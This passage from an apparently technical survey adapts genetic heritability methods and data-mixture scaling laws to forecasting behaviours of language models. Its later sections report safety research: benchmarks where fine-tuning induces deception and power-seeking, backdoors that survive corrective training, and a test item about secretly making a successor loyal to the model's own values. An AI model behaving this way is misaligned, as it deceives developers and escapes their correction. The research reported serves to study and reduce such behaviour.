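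Bloom and colleagues warn that a cross may exaggerate interactions because each variant is present in half of the offspring. When variants are rarer or more common than that, a larger share of the variance tends to be additive. Similarly, a developer who tests extreme mixtures will probably find more interaction than one who stays close to the current mixture.

### Variance from effects too small to find

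By 2010, family studies had put the heritability of human height at about 0.8, but the roughly 50 variants that genome-wide studies had found explained only 5% of the variance. Geneticists called the gap missing heritability. Some suspected that interactions explained it, and others suspected rare variants or inherited chemical marks on DNA.

Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, showed that much of the gap came from effects too small to detect one at a time. (A SNP is a variant that differs by a single letter.) Instead of looking for individual variants, they estimated the variance that 294,831 variants explain together. They began with the relatedness of each pair of people, j and k:

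Aⱼₖ = average over variants of (xⱼ − 2p)(xₖ − 2p) / 2p(1 − p)

Here x is the number of copies of a variant a person carries and p is its frequency, so 2p is the average number of copies. The product is positive when both people carry more copies than average or both carry fewer. Dividing by 2p(1 − p) puts common and rare variants on the same scale.

They then removed people until no pair was more closely related than distant cousins, which left 3,925. Close relatives share homes and diets as well as DNA, but two strangers who happen to share slightly more DNA than average have no particular reason to share an environment. If genes matter, such pairs should also be slightly more alike in height. For additive effects, the expected squared difference in height is

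E[(yⱼ − yₖ)²] = 2V − 2VₐAⱼₖ

where V is the total variance and Vₐ is the additive variance that the variants explain. Plotting squared differences against relatedness therefore gives a line whose intercept is 2V and whose slope is −2Vₐ. With height in standard units, the intercept was 1.98 and the slope −1.01, so the variants explained 1.01 / 1.98, or 51% of the variance. A more precise method gave 45%, with a standard error of 8 points.

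The researchers attributed the rest of the gap to variants that their DNA chips did not measure. A measured variant captures the effect of an unmeasured neighbour only to the extent that people inherit the two together, and the effects of rare variants are captured poorly. When the researchers assumed that the variants affecting height were mostly rare, their estimate rose to 84%, with a standard error of 16 points. Later work supported their explanation that many of the missing effects were small. With a sample more than a thousand times larger, Yengo and colleagues identified individual variants that together explain 40% of the variance in people of European ancestry.

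The same method would suit a developer with more data groups than trained models. The developer would calculate how similar each pair of mixtures is, then check whether models with similar mixtures have similar sycophancy rates. In the example with a total variance of 16, the intercept would be 32 and the slope −18. With n models and K groups whose weights vary independently, the standard error of h² is roughly √(2K) / n. For 1,000 groups and 200 models, the standard error is about 0.22, small enough to distinguish an h² of 0.56 from zero but not from 0.3.

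Ridge regression, which estimates all the effects at once but penalises large ones, gives another estimate of h². *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (Frouin, Dandine-Roulland and colleagues, 2020) relates the best penalty λ to h² by the formula h² = p / (p + λ), where p is the number of predictors, all on a common scale. A developer can find the best penalty by checking which one gives the most accurate predictions for held-out models. If there are 1,000 groups of training data as predictors and the best penalty is 778, h² is about 0.56.

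Missing heritability could arise with training data too. If a developer groups documents by website but sycophancy depends on their tone, the website labels are imperfect stand-ins for tone. The regression would then give a low h² even if the data strongly influenced sycophancy.

### Tracing the variance to parts of the genome or corpus

Many genome-wide studies publish only a summary statistic for each variant, χ², which measures its association with the trait and averages 1 if there is no association. In large studies the average is well above 1, which could result from thousands of small effects or from confounding, such as differences in ancestry.

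Bulik-Sullivan, Loh and colleagues (2015), in *LD Score Regression Distinguishes Confounding from Polygenicity in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, separate the two by using linkage. A variant's LD score, ℓ, is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. A variant with a high score stands in for many others and is more likely to pick up real effects. Confounding from ancestry should raise the statistics of high-scoring and low-scoring variants about equally. The expected statistic for variant j is

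E[χ²ⱼ] = Nh²ℓⱼ / M + Na + 1

where N is the number of people, M the number of variants, and a the contribution of confounding. With 50,000 people, a million variants and an h² of 0.5, a variant with an LD score of 20 has an expected statistic of 1.5, and one with a score of 100 has 3.5. Confounding would add the same amount to both. Geneticists can therefore estimate h² from the slope of the line and confounding from its intercept. In a study of schizophrenia, the average statistic was 1.61 and the intercept 1.07, so confounding explained at most about a ninth of the excess over 1.

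Finucane, Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *Partitioning heritability by functional annotation using genome-wide association summary statistics*, extended the method to find which parts of the genome contribute most to heritability. They calculated a separate LD score for each category of DNA, such as protein-coding DNA, and regressed the χ² statistics on all the scores together. A category contributes a lot if variants linked to it have unusually high χ² statistics. They defined enrichment as a category's share of heritability divided by its share of variants. DNA that has changed little during mammalian evolution contained 2.6% of the variants but accounted for about 35% of the heritability on average across several traits, an enrichment of about 13.

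Leaving out a relevant category can badly distort the result. In one simulation, Finucane and colleagues placed all the effects in narrow strips beside the regions they were testing, so the regions' true enrichment was zero. A model with only two categories, inside and outside those regions, greatly overestimated the enrichment, while a model with 53 overlapping categories was more accurate.

Developers who assign mixtures at random can partition the variance more directly. If the weights vary independently, each group contributes a² times the variance of its weight, and the contributions add up. Suppose forum text makes up 5% of a corpus and contributes 2.7 of the 9 units of additive variance. Its share of the variance is then 30%, and its enrichment is 6. This would make forum text a good place to look for influential data. A share of variance has no sign, however, so it doesn't indicate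 whether forum text raises or lowers sycophancy. And if comment sections are the real cause but have no group of their own, the analysis may attribute their effect to forum text, much as in the simulation.

The LD score method would be difficult to apply to a collection of existing models. It needs association statistics for thousands of data features, and there are few models to compare. It also assumes that confounding is unrelated to LD score. A quality filter could break this assumption if it confounded the associations and also made many text features correlate, which would raise their LD scores.

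### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) independently developed a version of this design for machine learning in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection. For each test photograph, they recorded how strongly each classifier favoured the correct label over the highest-scoring wrong one, and fitted a linear regression to these values. The regression had one predictor for each training photograph, equal to 1 if the classifier was trained on it and 0 if not. It penalised non-zero effects, on the assumption that most training photographs have no influence on a given prediction. They call the fitted equation a datamodel.

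On new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true outputs, which here are expected values that average out the randomness of training. The correlation therefore shows that interactions were small compared with additive effects, but it does not show how much a single run varies. In the invented example, a perfect additive predictor would have a correlation of √(9/16), or 0.75, with single runs and √(9/12), or 0.87, with averages over many seeds. Without interactions, the second correlation would reach 1 however large the seed variance was.

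Single predictions often depended on few training examples. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training photographs (0.4% of the total) made the classifier get that photograph wrong. In contrast, Olmo 3's sycophancy barely changed when researchers removed 60,000 examples, possibly because a sycophancy rate averages over many questions. If each answer depends on a different handful of examples, the average will depend on many.

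Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the design into a test for cheaper methods that estimate each example's influence, for instance from gradients. Most such methods assume that influences are additive. The test has these steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
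4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples. It compares only the order of the outputs, so it is not a share of variance. A method that made every effect ten times too large would score just as well, even though its forecasts of the size of a change would be useless. Seed variance limits the score. In the invented example, if the outputs follow a bell curve, predictions from the exact additive effects would score only about 0.73 against single runs.

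Full datamodels are practical only for models that take little compute to train. The classifiers took 17 seconds each, so one machine with eight processors could have trained all 300,000 in about a week. Park and colleagues describe the compute required for larger systems as often prohibitive. With language models, developers have to use far fewer runs and much coarser data groups.

### Variance in an alignment benchmark

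Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, partition the variance of misaligned behaviour. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, tests whether forecasters can predict a model's behaviour from the dataset it will be fine-tuned on. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. Ten datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one kind of bad behaviour in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. Six contain accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real fine-tuning collections, and in most of these, bad examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

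For each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sampled 20 answers per question. They treated the outcome as binary, counting a failure mode as having "emerged" if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase exceeded a threshold based on how much the same model had drifted after training on the six factual datasets.

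The variance analysis uses 2,336 combinations of model, dataset and failure mode. The failure mode emerged in 574 of them. The researchers first measured how much of the variance the average for each failure mode explains. Within each failure mode, they then added the differences between datasets, followed by the differences between models. They labelled the remainder as interaction between model and dataset. The last column below includes a standard correction for the number of averages fitted.

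| Source | Reported share | Approximate share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Dataset | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Model | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Remainder | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The correction matters because the analysis fits averages for 20 datasets and 12 models to only about 146 outcomes per failure mode. Even if the outcomes were random, the dataset averages would explain about 13% of the variance and the model averages about 8%. Chen and colleagues describe the reported shares as ceilings. After correction, the dataset still explains more of the variance than any other single factor, which is evidence that the choice of data matters for these behaviours.

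The order of the steps also favours the datasets. The order would make no difference if the researchers had trained every model on every dataset, but they carried out only 154 of the 240 possible pairings. They trained just three of the 12 models on one of the two real collections, for example, and if those three happened to be unusually susceptible, the analysis would attribute part of their susceptibility to the data. The share for models is also hard to interpret, because the threshold for emergence differs from model to model and is based on only six fine-tuning runs. A model whose behaviour varied erratically in those runs has a high threshold, so it appears more robust.

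The remainder may be real interaction, with some datasets corrupting some models and not others, or it may be noise. The researchers simulated fresh samples of answers for the test set and found that 2.2% of the labels would change. Changes at that rate could account for at most about 0.13 of the variance in the labels, so sampling answers cannot explain the whole remainder. But this check keeps each trained model fixed, so it misses the effect of the training seed. To separate seed variance from interaction, the researchers would have to fine-tune the same model on the same dataset several times.

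Turning a continuous change into a yes-or-no outcome can also create interactions. Suppose a bad dataset adds 2 units of liability and a mild one adds 1, a susceptible model adds 1 and a robust one adds 0, and misbehaviour emerges above a total of 2.5. Only the susceptible model trained on the bad dataset crosses the threshold, so the outcomes show an interaction even though the underlying effects are additive. Repeating the analysis on the change in the rate of misaligned answers, or on the liability scale, would show how much of the remainder arises this way.

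If the interaction is real, an effect estimated across several models is only an average. Weine, Smith and colleagues examine the same problem in *Tradeoffs in Modeling Context Dependency in Complex Trait Genetics*, for genetic effects that differ between groups such as men and women. Separate estimates remove the bias of averaging but are noisier, because each uses less data. With two equally large and equally noisy groups, separate estimates are more accurate only if the true effects differ by more than √2 times the standard error of one separate estimate. For example, if a developer measures a dataset's effect on each of two models with a standard error of 2 percentage points, pooling is more accurate unless the true effects differ by more than 2.8 points. For most of the human traits they examined, Weine and colleagues found that estimating a single variant's effect separately by sex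 increased the error from noise more than it reduced the error from bias. Separate estimates were more useful when many variants were considered together.

### Why a share of variance belongs to a population

The 0.33 for datasets depends on the researchers' choice of datasets, so it doesn't describe misalignment in general. They included both deliberately corrupted datasets and harmless ones, and this contrast creates much of the variance between datasets. Among 20 ordinary fine-tuning collections, the share would probably be much smaller, just as h² falls when a developer's mixtures are more alike.

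Human genetics has the same problem even when the effects hardly change. The 12,111 height variants explain 40% of the variance in people of European ancestry but only about 10–20% in other populations. Yengo and colleagues found similar effect sizes across ancestries, and they attribute the drop mainly to differences in how common the variants are and which nearby variants they are correlated with. A developer who moves from one corpus to another faces both differences, because the typical weights change and a label such as "forum text" may go with different topics and styles. Estimates of the effects are therefore safer to carry over than an estimate of h², but they still need checking.

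### High heritability without accurate prediction

A high h² shows that additive effects explain much of the variance, but a developer has to know what those effects are to make a forecast. Yang and colleagues estimated the combined contribution of 294,831 variants from 3,925 people, but that sample was far too small to estimate each variant's effect accurately. Frouin and colleagues conclude that high heritability does not imply accurate prediction when the variants outnumber the people.

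A formula that Daetwyler and colleagues derived in 2008 gives a rough idea of the loss. If M independent predictors each have a small effect and researchers estimate them from N individuals, then the predictions explain about this share of the trait's variance in new individuals:

h² × Nh² / (Nh² + M)

With an h² of 0.56, 200 trained models and 1,000 data groups, the predictions would explain only 0.06 of the behaviour's variation. Their correlation with the true additive values would be 0.32, close to the accuracy of 0.3 in the earlier 1,000-group example, where removing the 50 groups that looked worst lowered sycophancy by 1.5 points instead of 5.2. Even 2,000 models would raise the share of variation explained only to 0.30.

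Merging the 1,000 groups into 20 larger ones would raise the share to 0.48 with the original 200 models if h² stayed at 0.56. It would stay that high only if the groups merged together had similar effects. If a larger group contains some data that raise sycophancy and some that lower it, their effects cancel, and reweighting the group barely changes sycophancy.

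## Scaling laws for data mixtures

Researchers who choose pretraining mixtures usually work with a few broad domains, such as code, books and encyclopedia articles, rather than trying to estimate the effects of a thousand small data groups. They predict the model's loss on held-out text, which is much easier to measure than a behaviour. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. Lower is better. A mixture law is a formula that predicts the loss from the weights of the domains.

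The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train small "proxy" models on a variety of mixtures.
2. Measure each model's loss on held-out text.
3. Fit a formula that gives the loss from the weights.
4. Extrapolate the formula to the size and token count of the planned run.
5. Find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss and train the large model on it.

Some methods skip the fourth step. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RegMix*, apply the best predicted mixture directly to a far larger model.

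### An exponential law

An early and influential formula comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*. They began with models of 70 and 160 million parameters trained on five different mixtures of code and web pages. Once they had subtracted a constant from the loss on each domain, its logarithm changed in a straight line with the domain's weight. For M domains, they extended this to

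Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁w₁ + tᵢ₂w₂ + … + tᵢₘwₘ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from domain i, and each w is the weight of a training domain. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ sets the size of the removable part. Each tᵢⱼ measures how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means it helps. If t is −3 for code and 0 for books, moving ten percentage points of weight from books to code multiplies the removable loss by exp(−0.3), or about 0.74.

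Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of three domains and tested it on eight others. For web pages, the average error in predicted loss was 0.008, compared with 0.105 for always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses. When they fitted it to five domains, most pairs had little effect on each other. The exceptions included dialogue, which helped the model on internet text, and symbolic data, which hurt it on prose.

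Three laws, used in sequence, extended the predictions to larger runs. The first extrapolated from short runs to longer ones, the second extrapolated from small models to larger ones, and the mixing law then predicted the loss for untried mixtures. The mixture chosen this way brought a billion-parameter model to about the loss that the default mixture would have reached with 48% more training steps.

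### The additive and joint laws

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mixture, the model's size and the amount of data into one formula. Their additive law for k domains is

L = E + 1 / (C₁w₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖwₖ^γₖ) + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss on some target text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and α describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and B and β do the same for data. Each C measures how much a domain helps, and its γ controls how quickly the benefit levels off. E is a constant. The first two terms add up to the loss floor, which is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data.

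The mixture appears only in the floor. If a developer compares two mixtures at the same N and D, the last two terms cancel, so the difference in loss is the same at every scale, and so is the best mixture. A developer could therefore find the best mixture using only small models. In the earlier sections' notation, every effect a is independent of model size.

The joint law drops this assumption by letting A and B depend on the mixture:

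A(w) = (p₁w₁ + … + pₖwₖ)^u

B(w) = (q₁w₁ + … + qₖwₖ)^v

The p's and q's are further coefficients, one per domain, and u and v are fitted exponents. The best mixture can now change with scale. In an invented example, a web-heavy mixture has a floor of 2.00 and an A of 30, and a book-heavy mixture has a floor of 1.95 and an A of 60. If α is 0.3 and the data term is ignored, the losses at 100 million parameters are 2.12 for the web-heavy mixture and 2.19 for the book-heavy one. At 10 billion parameters, they are 2.03 and 2.01. The ranking reverses at about 1.8 billion parameters, so a developer who tested only small models would choose the wrong mixture for a large one.

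Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven domains, and tested the predictions on models of 3 and 7 billion. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.3% on filtered web text to 4.5% on Wikipedia. The joint law reduced the Wikipedia error to 2.1% but raised the error on code from 1.2% to 2.5%. Averaged over domains, the two laws' errors were nearly equal (1.4% and 1.3%), although the joint law has 33 parameters and the additive law has 19.

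About ten different mixtures were enough to fit the laws for four domains, and about twenty for six or eight. The main experiment used more mixtures than this, and its small runs took about four times as much computation in total as the 7-billion-parameter run they were meant to predict. The method saves computation only if the developer tries fewer mixtures or plans a much larger final run.

### Whether the best mixture changes with scale

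Some proxy methods choose a mixture using a small model and apply it unchanged to a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods assume mixtures rank roughly the same at both sizes. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why the ranking might change, and a direct test.

In their theory, each domain is a collection of skills. Domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has rare skills of its own. A model has room for a limited number, so the rare skills compete. Giving a domain more weight makes its skills more worth learning, at the expense of the others. The predicted loss on domain i is

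Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ / xᵢ^bᵢ + Aᵢ / (Dwᵢ)^sᵢ + Eᵢ

where xᵢ is the capacity that the model devotes to the domain and Dwᵢ is the number of tokens it sees from that domain. The remaining letters are constants for each domain. The second term is noise from learning skills from a limited number of examples.

If only the capacity term mattered, the best training mixture at any scale would match the text on which the developer wants a low loss. The noise term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. The relative size of the two terms depends on N and D, so the best mixture does too.

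Dai and Zheng fitted this formula to models with 200 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens from 25 mixtures of Wikipedia, code, books and a question-and-answer site. They used this one fit to calculate the best mixtures for that scale and for a larger one, with 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. When they trained models at the larger scale, the mixture calculated for that scale gave a lower loss than both the small-scale mixture and the mixture from the additive law.

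A test with seven domains was less clear-cut. The researchers extrapolated from 122 million parameters to a billion, and the adjusted mixture again beat the unadjusted one. However, it only tied with a mixture from the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted to many runs at several scales, including the target scale. So the best mixture shifts with scale, but a law that omits this shift can still yield a good mixture if it is fitted to large enough runs.

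Part of the shift may come from repetition. At a weight of 10%, a run of 1.2 billion tokens goes through a dataset of 120 million tokens once, and a run of 19.2 billion goes through it 16 times. The model learns much less from the last passes than from the first. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of good Wikipedia articles with web pages and looked for the best share of each. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, they first estimated the best share from a run one sixteenth as long as the target run. The estimate was wrong by 0.85, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. When they also shrank the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth of its size, so that the short run repeated it as often as the full run would, the error fell to 0.10.

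Another remedy was to find the best share at two run lengths and extrapolate to the target length. This gave an error of 0.09, but the two runs used 19% of the target's tokens for each mixture tried. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching the repetition in a single short run made the prediction worse.

### Comparison with the genetic approach

| | Mixture laws | Genetic approach |
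|---|---|---|
| Data groups | Usually 3 to 17 broad domains | Hundreds or thousands of small groups |
| Trait | Average loss on held-out text | Rate of a behaviour |
| Shape of the response | A curve, fitted over widely different mixtures | A straight line, for small changes |
| Transfer | To larger models and longer runs | To other populations or corpora |

Mixture laws become harder to fit as the number of groups grows. With 1,000 groups, the exponential law has 1,002 coefficients for each target and the additive law has 2,005. A developer with 200 trained models could not fit either law without strong extra assumptions. Genetic methods could still roughly estimate h² from 200 models, but their forecasts would be poor.

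Loss is also a much easier trait to measure precisely than sycophancy. The held-out sets that Zhou and colleagues used contain 131,072 tokens, each of which gives a graded score, whereas a test of 1,000 questions gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

Small percentage errors can make a law look better than it is, because loss often varies little between mixtures. In the three-domain experiment, losses on web pages ran from about 3.0 to 3.3, so always guessing the midpoint was already accurate to about 3%. An error of 1% or 2% would be a modest improvement on that guess. The share of variance explained is more informative. *Aioli* (2024) fitted the exponential law in six data settings and found that it explained 99.1% of the variance on average, leaving less than 1% for seeds, measurement error and misfit combined. However, this figure is specific to the mixtures tested, just as a heritability estimate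 is specific to the population studied.

The difference between a curve and a line is smaller than it looks. Taking logarithms of the exponential law gives

log(Lᵢ − cᵢ) = log kᵢ + tᵢ₁w₁ + … + tᵢₘwₘ

so the effects are additive on a transformed scale, much as they are on the liability scale for threshold traits. On the original scale, the effect of domain j is its slope, tᵢⱼ × (Lᵢ − cᵢ), which shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum. For a small enough change in the weights, this is the same first-order forecast as before.

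Under the exponential law, moving weight from one domain to another always changes a given loss in the same direction, however much weight has already moved. The best mixture for a single target is therefore 100% of one domain. A balanced mixture can be best only when the developer adds up the losses on several kinds of text. If sycophancy followed a law of this form, minimising it alone would likewise put all the weight on the least sycophantic domain. To get a balanced mixture, the developer would have to include other traits, as in a selection index.

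The additive law assumes that the data mixture has the same effect at every scale, just as a geneticist who applies effects measured in one population to another assumes that they are the same in both. The joint law lets the effect of the mixture vary with scale, much as the best crop variety in one field may be only second best in another. Because model sizes are ordered, developers can measure an effect at several sizes and extrapolate the trend. Geneticists cannot do this across human populations, which have no such ordering.

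### Where the curve breaks

All of these laws are smooth functions of the mixture weights, but what a model learns can change abruptly as the weights change. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of 320,000 invented people and mixed them with web text. They trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens and asked for facts such as a person's birthplace. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and climbed steadily above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the mixture and 80% when they made up 40%.

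More training did not remove the threshold. Accuracy was still near zero when the researchers held the weight at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 16 times as many tokens, showing it each biography about 3,000 times.

Their explanation treats the model as a container of fixed size. Suppose that biographies have weight r and that each fact turns up with frequency p within them. Using one more bit of capacity to store facts lowers the total loss by r × p. Using it on web text lowers the loss by (1 − r) times whatever web text still has to offer. While web text offers more, the best use of the model's capacity is to store no facts at all. Larger models have already learned most of what is useful in web text, so for them facts become worthwhile at a lower weight. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as a power law with exponent α, the critical weight is roughly proportional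 to

1 / (p × M^(α+1))

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. When they measured the lowest frequency at which models of different sizes learned a fact, the exponent was 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

The theory also implies that a model can learn more when some of its training data are removed. With 1.28 million biographies in its training data, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from them. Discarding half of the biographies and repeating the rest more often raised accuracy over the whole set to 37%, but discarding only three eighths left it near zero.

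Below such a threshold, every measured effect is about zero, so a proxy model cannot be used to predict that the data will matter in a larger one. The curvature check suggested earlier, which repeats the change at half size, would not help because both changes would have measured effects near zero. Switching to the liability scale would not help either, because the jump also appears in the loss itself.

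Performance may change more smoothly with real corpora. Gu and colleagues note that a varied dataset contains facts with many different thresholds, so average performance across them can rise smoothly even though performance on each fact jumps. This should make broad traits easier to forecast than single items of knowledge.

A behaviour's response can also change direction as a data group's share grows. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a persona planted in the fine-tuning data appeared most often when the planted examples made up an intermediate share. The exponential law cannot reproduce that pattern, because with two data groups its curve either always rises or always falls.

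### From loss to alignment-relevant behaviour

The laws above predict loss, and loss is not a behaviour. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, add a step that converts it into test scores:

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + … + kₙLₙ + B))

The L's are losses on different held-out datasets, and the other letters are fitted constants. The curve is S-shaped, like the one that converts liability into a rate. The researchers fitted it for 14 tests of ability, using more than 200 held-out datasets. Fitting the curve takes little compute because a single training run produces many pairs of losses and scores as it proceeds.

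They combined it with a mixture law in which the effects of model size and mixture multiply, and fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active for any one token). With the mixture the law selected, a model with 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active) scored up to 3% higher than with mixtures from earlier methods, and the search used half as much compute.

A developer could try the same approach for sycophancy. They would hold out one set of texts with flattering replies to mistaken users and another with polite corrections. A mixture law would predict the loss on each set, and an S-shaped curve would convert the two losses into a rate of sycophancy. It is an open question whether the conversion would still hold after fine-tuning, one stage of which nearly tripled Olmo 3's sycophancy.

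The closest thing to a mixture curve for toxicity is an experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added toxic text until it made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five points. The models became steadily better at recognising toxic statements, while general knowledge was best with a moderate amount of toxic text. Six mixtures could support a simple fitted curve, but a model that can recognise toxicity may or may not produce toxic text. The total amount of data also grew with the toxic share, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the weights. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives how performance depends on the share of bad data, but the performance it predicts is again general quality on clean text.

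One set of scaling laws does concern alignment directly. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how the effort needed to correct a misbehaviour grows with model size. The studies were preregistered, meaning that Canale published the analysis plan and decision rule before looking at the results. The effort to bring a given risk down to a fixed target is

effort = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters and effort is the computation spent on corrective training. If α is below 1, correction takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to the model. The intervals below are wide enough to cover all the analyses within each study jointly.

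| What the training corrects | Models | α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia, up to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Relatively easier with size |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively easier with size |
| Stated power-seeking and similar dispositions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively easier with size |
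| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. When the corrective training did not include the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes, so there was no exponent to estimate.

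With an exponent of 0.48, a model 144 times larger needs about 11 times as much computation to correct its stated dispositions, but only about a thirteenth as many examples. The result for false answers is weaker than it looks, because the target error rate was 10% and the untrained models' rate fell from 53% at the smallest size to 12% at the largest, which left the largest model little to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined.

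These laws do not predict the effect of reweighting. Canale varied model size and the number of corrective examples but used the same kind of corrective data throughout. The exponents therefore do not measure the effect of any data group, and a developer could not use them to choose between two pretraining mixtures.

They bear on two assumptions behind such a choice. The first is that a trend in small models continues in large ones. Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the growth at larger sizes, because the fastest-growing term makes up an increasing share of the total. For false answers and dispositions, the measured curves did steepen with size.

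The other assumption, that correcting one trait leaves the rest unchanged, did not always hold. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy changed the other two rates by 2 points or less. Lande's equation describes this kind of correlated response.

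A mixture law for sycophancy would also have to include model size. Before any corrective training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model agreed with the user's stated view in 61% of cases and the largest in 96%. On the liability scale, that is a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, twice the shift that preference tuning produced in Olmo 3 on a different test. The Qwen2.5 models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so size may not be the only cause. Canale notes that a base model with 70 million parameters cannot be meaningfully sycophantic, which limits how small the proxy models can be.

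## Experiments that add or remove data

The most direct way to measure a data group's effect is to train one model with the group and another without it. Breeders do much the same in selection experiments, keeping an unselected line of animals under the same conditions as the selected one. Mixture laws mostly predict loss, but several teams have now deliberately changed the training data and measured alignment-relevant behaviour.

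These experiments can test the additive equation's predictions. As derived earlier, if the equation holds for every possible mixture, a group with 1% of the weight can change a rate by at most one percentage point. If it holds only near the current mixture, the change can be larger, but doubling the dose should still double the effect.

### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or attack people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose that behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They left the control model's data unchanged. For other models, they filtered out text about AI, added synthetic documents amounting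 to about 1% of the tokens, or did both. The synthetic documents include news articles, research papers and film plots, and each describes an AI taking either the aligned or the misaligned action in a high-stakes situation.

The trait is the share of 4,174 two-option questions on which the model makes the misaligned choice. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Another AI model wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents cover only the situations in the article, essay and podcast questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The textbook questions therefore test whether an effect extends to situations the documents do not describe.

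| Change to the data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned-AI documents at the end only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Aligned-AI documents at the end only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
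| Filter plus aligned-AI documents throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

The aligned-AI documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions, and by almost as much on the textbook questions. If the additive equation held for every mixture, 1% of the data could not have lowered the rate by even half a percentage point. The actual drop was about 80 times larger, so the equation can only describe slopes near the current mixture, and those slopes must be very steep.

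The documents' content mattered as well as their positive view of AI. In a separate comparison, adding fiction with kind and reliable AI characters during midtraining lowered misalignment much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did. "Positive text about AI" is therefore too broad to treat as a single data group with a single effect.

Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained only one per condition, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary with the random seed. Chance probably doesn't explain a fall of 36 points, but it could explain a rise of 6.

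Rates near 50% are also hard to interpret, because each question appears with its options in both orders and a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The control had the strongest preference for one position of all the base models. Some of its 45% may therefore reflect the order of the options, which would make filtering look more effective than it was.

### The asymmetry as a test of additivity

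The misaligned-AI documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions. An additive model allows this asymmetry, because the two sets of documents are different data groups that can have different effects. Diminishing returns could also explain it. If the web already contains many stories about dangerous AI, more of them would add little, while stories of AI behaving well would be new.

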